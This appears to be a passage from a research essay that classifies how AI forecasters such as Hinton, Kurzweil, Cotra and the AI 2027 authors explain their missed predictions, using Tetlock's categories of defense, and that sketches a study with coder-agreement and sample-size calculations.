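These rules exclude several people. LeCun's remark about the table was wrong, but he doesn't seem to have answered for it. The published results report the 2022 superforecasters only as a group. De Neufville and Chollet revised their views without having missed a date. The AI 2027 forecasters' reply that their medians were already later than 2027 when they published is also excluded, because that date has not passed and their original footnote supports them.

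| Forecaster and miss | Error | Unmet conditions | Close call | Off on timing | Redefinition | Concession | New date | Changed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, chess champion by 1967 | Too fast | – | – | ? | – | – | – | – |
| Kurzweil, list for 2009 | Too fast | – | – | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | – |
| Hinton, radiologists | Too fast | ? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Amodei, 90% of code | Too fast | – | ? | – | Yes | – | – | – |
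| Musk, AGI by 2025 | Too fast | – | – | ? | – | – | Yes | – |
| AI 2027 authors, pace of progress in 2025 | Too fast | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI 2027 authors, nationalization in China | Too fast | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| AI 2027 authors, public concern | Too fast | – | – | – | ? | Yes | – | – |
| Cotra, benchmark scores for 2025 | Too fast | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Cotra, AI revenue for 2025 | Too slow | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
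| Caplan, exams | Too slow | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Seirawan, Kasparov to beat Deep Blue | Too slow | ? | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Clear (doubtful)** | | 0 (2) | 0 (1) | 3 (2) | 3 (1) | 7 (1) | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |

The other five defenses have no column because nobody in the table clearly used them. They are exogenous shock, unpredictability, right mistake, bad luck and prevented itself.

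Some of these entries could reasonably be classified differently. Simon's remark about a small error factor survives only in other people's accounts, and he made it after a computer had beaten the champion, so he was saying that the event had come late rather than that it was still to come. Musk's claim that what he says "will come to pass" was about his forecasts in general. Amodei's "70, 80, 90%" sounds like a close call, but he went on to say that the forecast had come true. Seirawan thought Kasparov had prepared badly, which could mean either that a condition of the forecast had failed or that Seirawan was surprised. Kurzweil did call some of his predictions wrong, but only three out of 147.

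Caplan's whole row is a little doubtful because his bet runs until 2029. The table includes him because he has said he will probably lose.

The AI 2027 authors count as having used the off-on-timing defense, though that may seem harsh given how openly they graded themselves. Kokotajlo wrote that "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" in a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. This is the same defense as Hinton's "factor of three", except that the AI 2027 authors also gave new numbers.

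The totals depend on what counts as one miss. Counting each forecaster only once would reduce the clear concessions from seven to four, because the AI 2027 authors made three and Cotra made two. Counting Kurzweil's three redefined predictions separately would raise the redefinitions from three to five and make redefinition the most common defense.

### Why close calls are rare

Tetlock's specialists who had been wrong rated the close-call defense at least 7.0 out of 9 for all three countries. There is only one case of it among the AI forecasters, and that case is doubtful. Ratings and counts aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

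The kind of question may affect which defense forecasters use. Tetlock asked experts which of several outcomes would hold after a fixed number of years, so those who were wrong could argue that the outcome they predicted nearly happened. AI forecasters more often predict when something will arrive, so when they miss a date, the natural response is to give a later one.

The table partly supports this idea. Seven of the 12 misses, shown in the first seven rows, are about when something would happen. The forecasters used the off-on-timing defense in five of those seven, including the two doubtful cases. In the other five misses, the forecasters had predicted a result, such as a score or the winner of a match, and none of them used the defense. But three of those five predictions were too slow, so the defense was available in only two.

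The other half of the idea has less support, because none of the five forecasts of a result led to a close-call defense. Tetlock's data don't fit it neatly either. The Canada specialists whose forecasts had missed rated the timing defense 8.0 and the close-call defense 7.6, even though their question had a fixed term.

It probably matters more whether the event can still happen and whether it depended on a single moment. Quebec can hold another referendum, and better AI can still arrive, so "not yet" makes sense for both. A coup or a referendum also has a moment when it could have gone the other way, while AI's share of a company's code grows gradually, with no single day on which it nearly reached 90 percent.

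### No outside shocks and no appeals to unpredictability

None of the nine forecasters blamed an unforeseeable outside event. Hinton came closest when he cited doctors' conservatism, but that was foreseeable, so it fits the unmet-conditions defense better. Forecasters who expected slow progress could have called the surge of investment in AI a shock, but none of those in the table did. Timeline forecasters can now cite the training pauses of 2026 as an outside event, so some may use this defense after 2027.

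None of the forecasters said that AI can't be predicted, either. Hinton refused to name an exact new year because he had been so wrong before, but he was talking about his own record. People who believe AI can't be forecast may not make public forecasts, or those who do make forecasts may avoid this defense because they want to be asked again. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

Nine AI forecasters are too few to show that the defenses none of them used are rare. If the nine were a random sample, a defense that 28 percent of all AI forecasters use would still be absent from the sample about one time in 20 (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

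### Probabilities and bare dates

The clearest contrast in the table is between forecasters who publish probabilities and those who give only dates. AI 2027 and Cotra regularly publish probabilities and conceded all five of their misses. Simon, Kurzweil, Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Seirawan gave no numerical probabilities, and only Hinton clearly conceded. Caplan falls in between because he gave no probability but bet on a carefully worded claim.

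The five concessions don't show that publishing probabilities makes people more honest. They all come from one team and one person, in posts they wrote to grade themselves, whereas interviewers raised the subject with Hinton and Amodei. Most of the five were also easier to make. Cotra had little to lose by admitting that a survey answer was too low, but the 90 percent forecast is one of Amodei's best-known statements, and he has a company to run.

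A more basic reason the "changed probability" column favors people who publish numbers is that readers can see the numbers change. The AI Futures Project introduced its April 2026 revision with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and anyone could compare the figures. AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website whose verdicts are partly written by AI, reports that Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AI's time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, then raised this to over 100 hours in March, after one model had reached about 12. If she had said only that AI would improve quickly, she would have had nothing to correct.

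Forecasters who were too slow seem to concede more often, but the table has only three of them. Cotra and Caplan conceded, and Seirawan did not clearly do so. Of the seven forecasters who were too fast on at least one prediction, three clearly conceded. Reclassifying one person could reverse the comparison. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because a forecaster who said something would not happen loses her easiest defense once it does.

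Forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress may also be harder to find. Keenable's list has only two among its 44 misses, one of them the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1960s forecast about chess. People who doubt a technology often give no date. Journalists have an occasion to write about an optimist's forecast when its deadline passes, but a skeptic's forecast usually fails when somebody publishes a test score, which can happen on any day.

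The table has the same bias towards well-known cases. Most of these forecasters are in it because they were famous, wrong and quoted afterwards, so it leaves out people whose misses got little attention and people who were right. It also lists fewer defenses for forecasters who said less about their misses. Hinton has an entry in six of the seven columns partly because interviewers kept asking him about radiologists for over a year. Musk never explained his 2025 date, so he has fewer entries than Hinton, who explained a good deal and eventually said what he had got wrong.

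### A study that could measure the frequencies

A proper study would have to start with forecasters chosen before anyone knew who was right, and two such groups already exist. The 169 participants in the 2022 tournament gave written reasons along with their probabilities, according to Hadshar, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses a survey of 421 respondents whose forecast dates have all passed. Surveying the same AI forecasters again is also feasible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the dates a panel of machine learning researchers gave in 2016 and 2019, though comparing dates doesn't show how people explain a missed prediction.

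Like Tetlock, researchers would interview everyone, including those who had been right. They would first ask an open question, such as "Why did this turn out as it did?", and then read out the defenses for rating. The open answers would show how often people think of each defense themselves, and comparing them with the ratings would show how much Tetlock's method had prompted his experts. Researchers would count people who refused to answer separately, so that they weren't mistaken for people with no defense.

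Two coders would then classify the answers without knowing who had given them or, as far as possible, whether the forecast had come true. Raw agreement between coders is misleading for rare defenses. Suppose each coder finds a close call in 10 percent of the answers and they agree on 90 percent of all answers. Coders who marked answers at random at those rates would already agree on 82 percent (0.1² + 0.9²). Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is

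κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. That is a mediocre score for coders who seemed to agree nine times out of ten.

The researchers would need about 96 independent misses to estimate how common a defense is to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. They would need 59 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one use of a defense that appears in 5 percent of replies. The 2022 tournament could provide enough people, but many of them missed the same few questions about AI benchmarks, so the researchers would also need questions on other subjects.

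Researchers can't tell from existing groups whether the form of a question affects the defense, because forecasters chose their own questions or all answered the same ones. They would need a new tournament that assigns people to questions at random. Half would predict when an AI will first reach a certain score, and half would predict which of three ranges the best score will fall in after two years. Within each half, some would give probabilities and others a single answer. If the people with "when" questions used the timing defense more after a miss, the form of the question would be the likely cause. In the same interviews, researchers could also present a rival's failed forecast with the same defense, to find out how many people accept from others a defense they use themselves.
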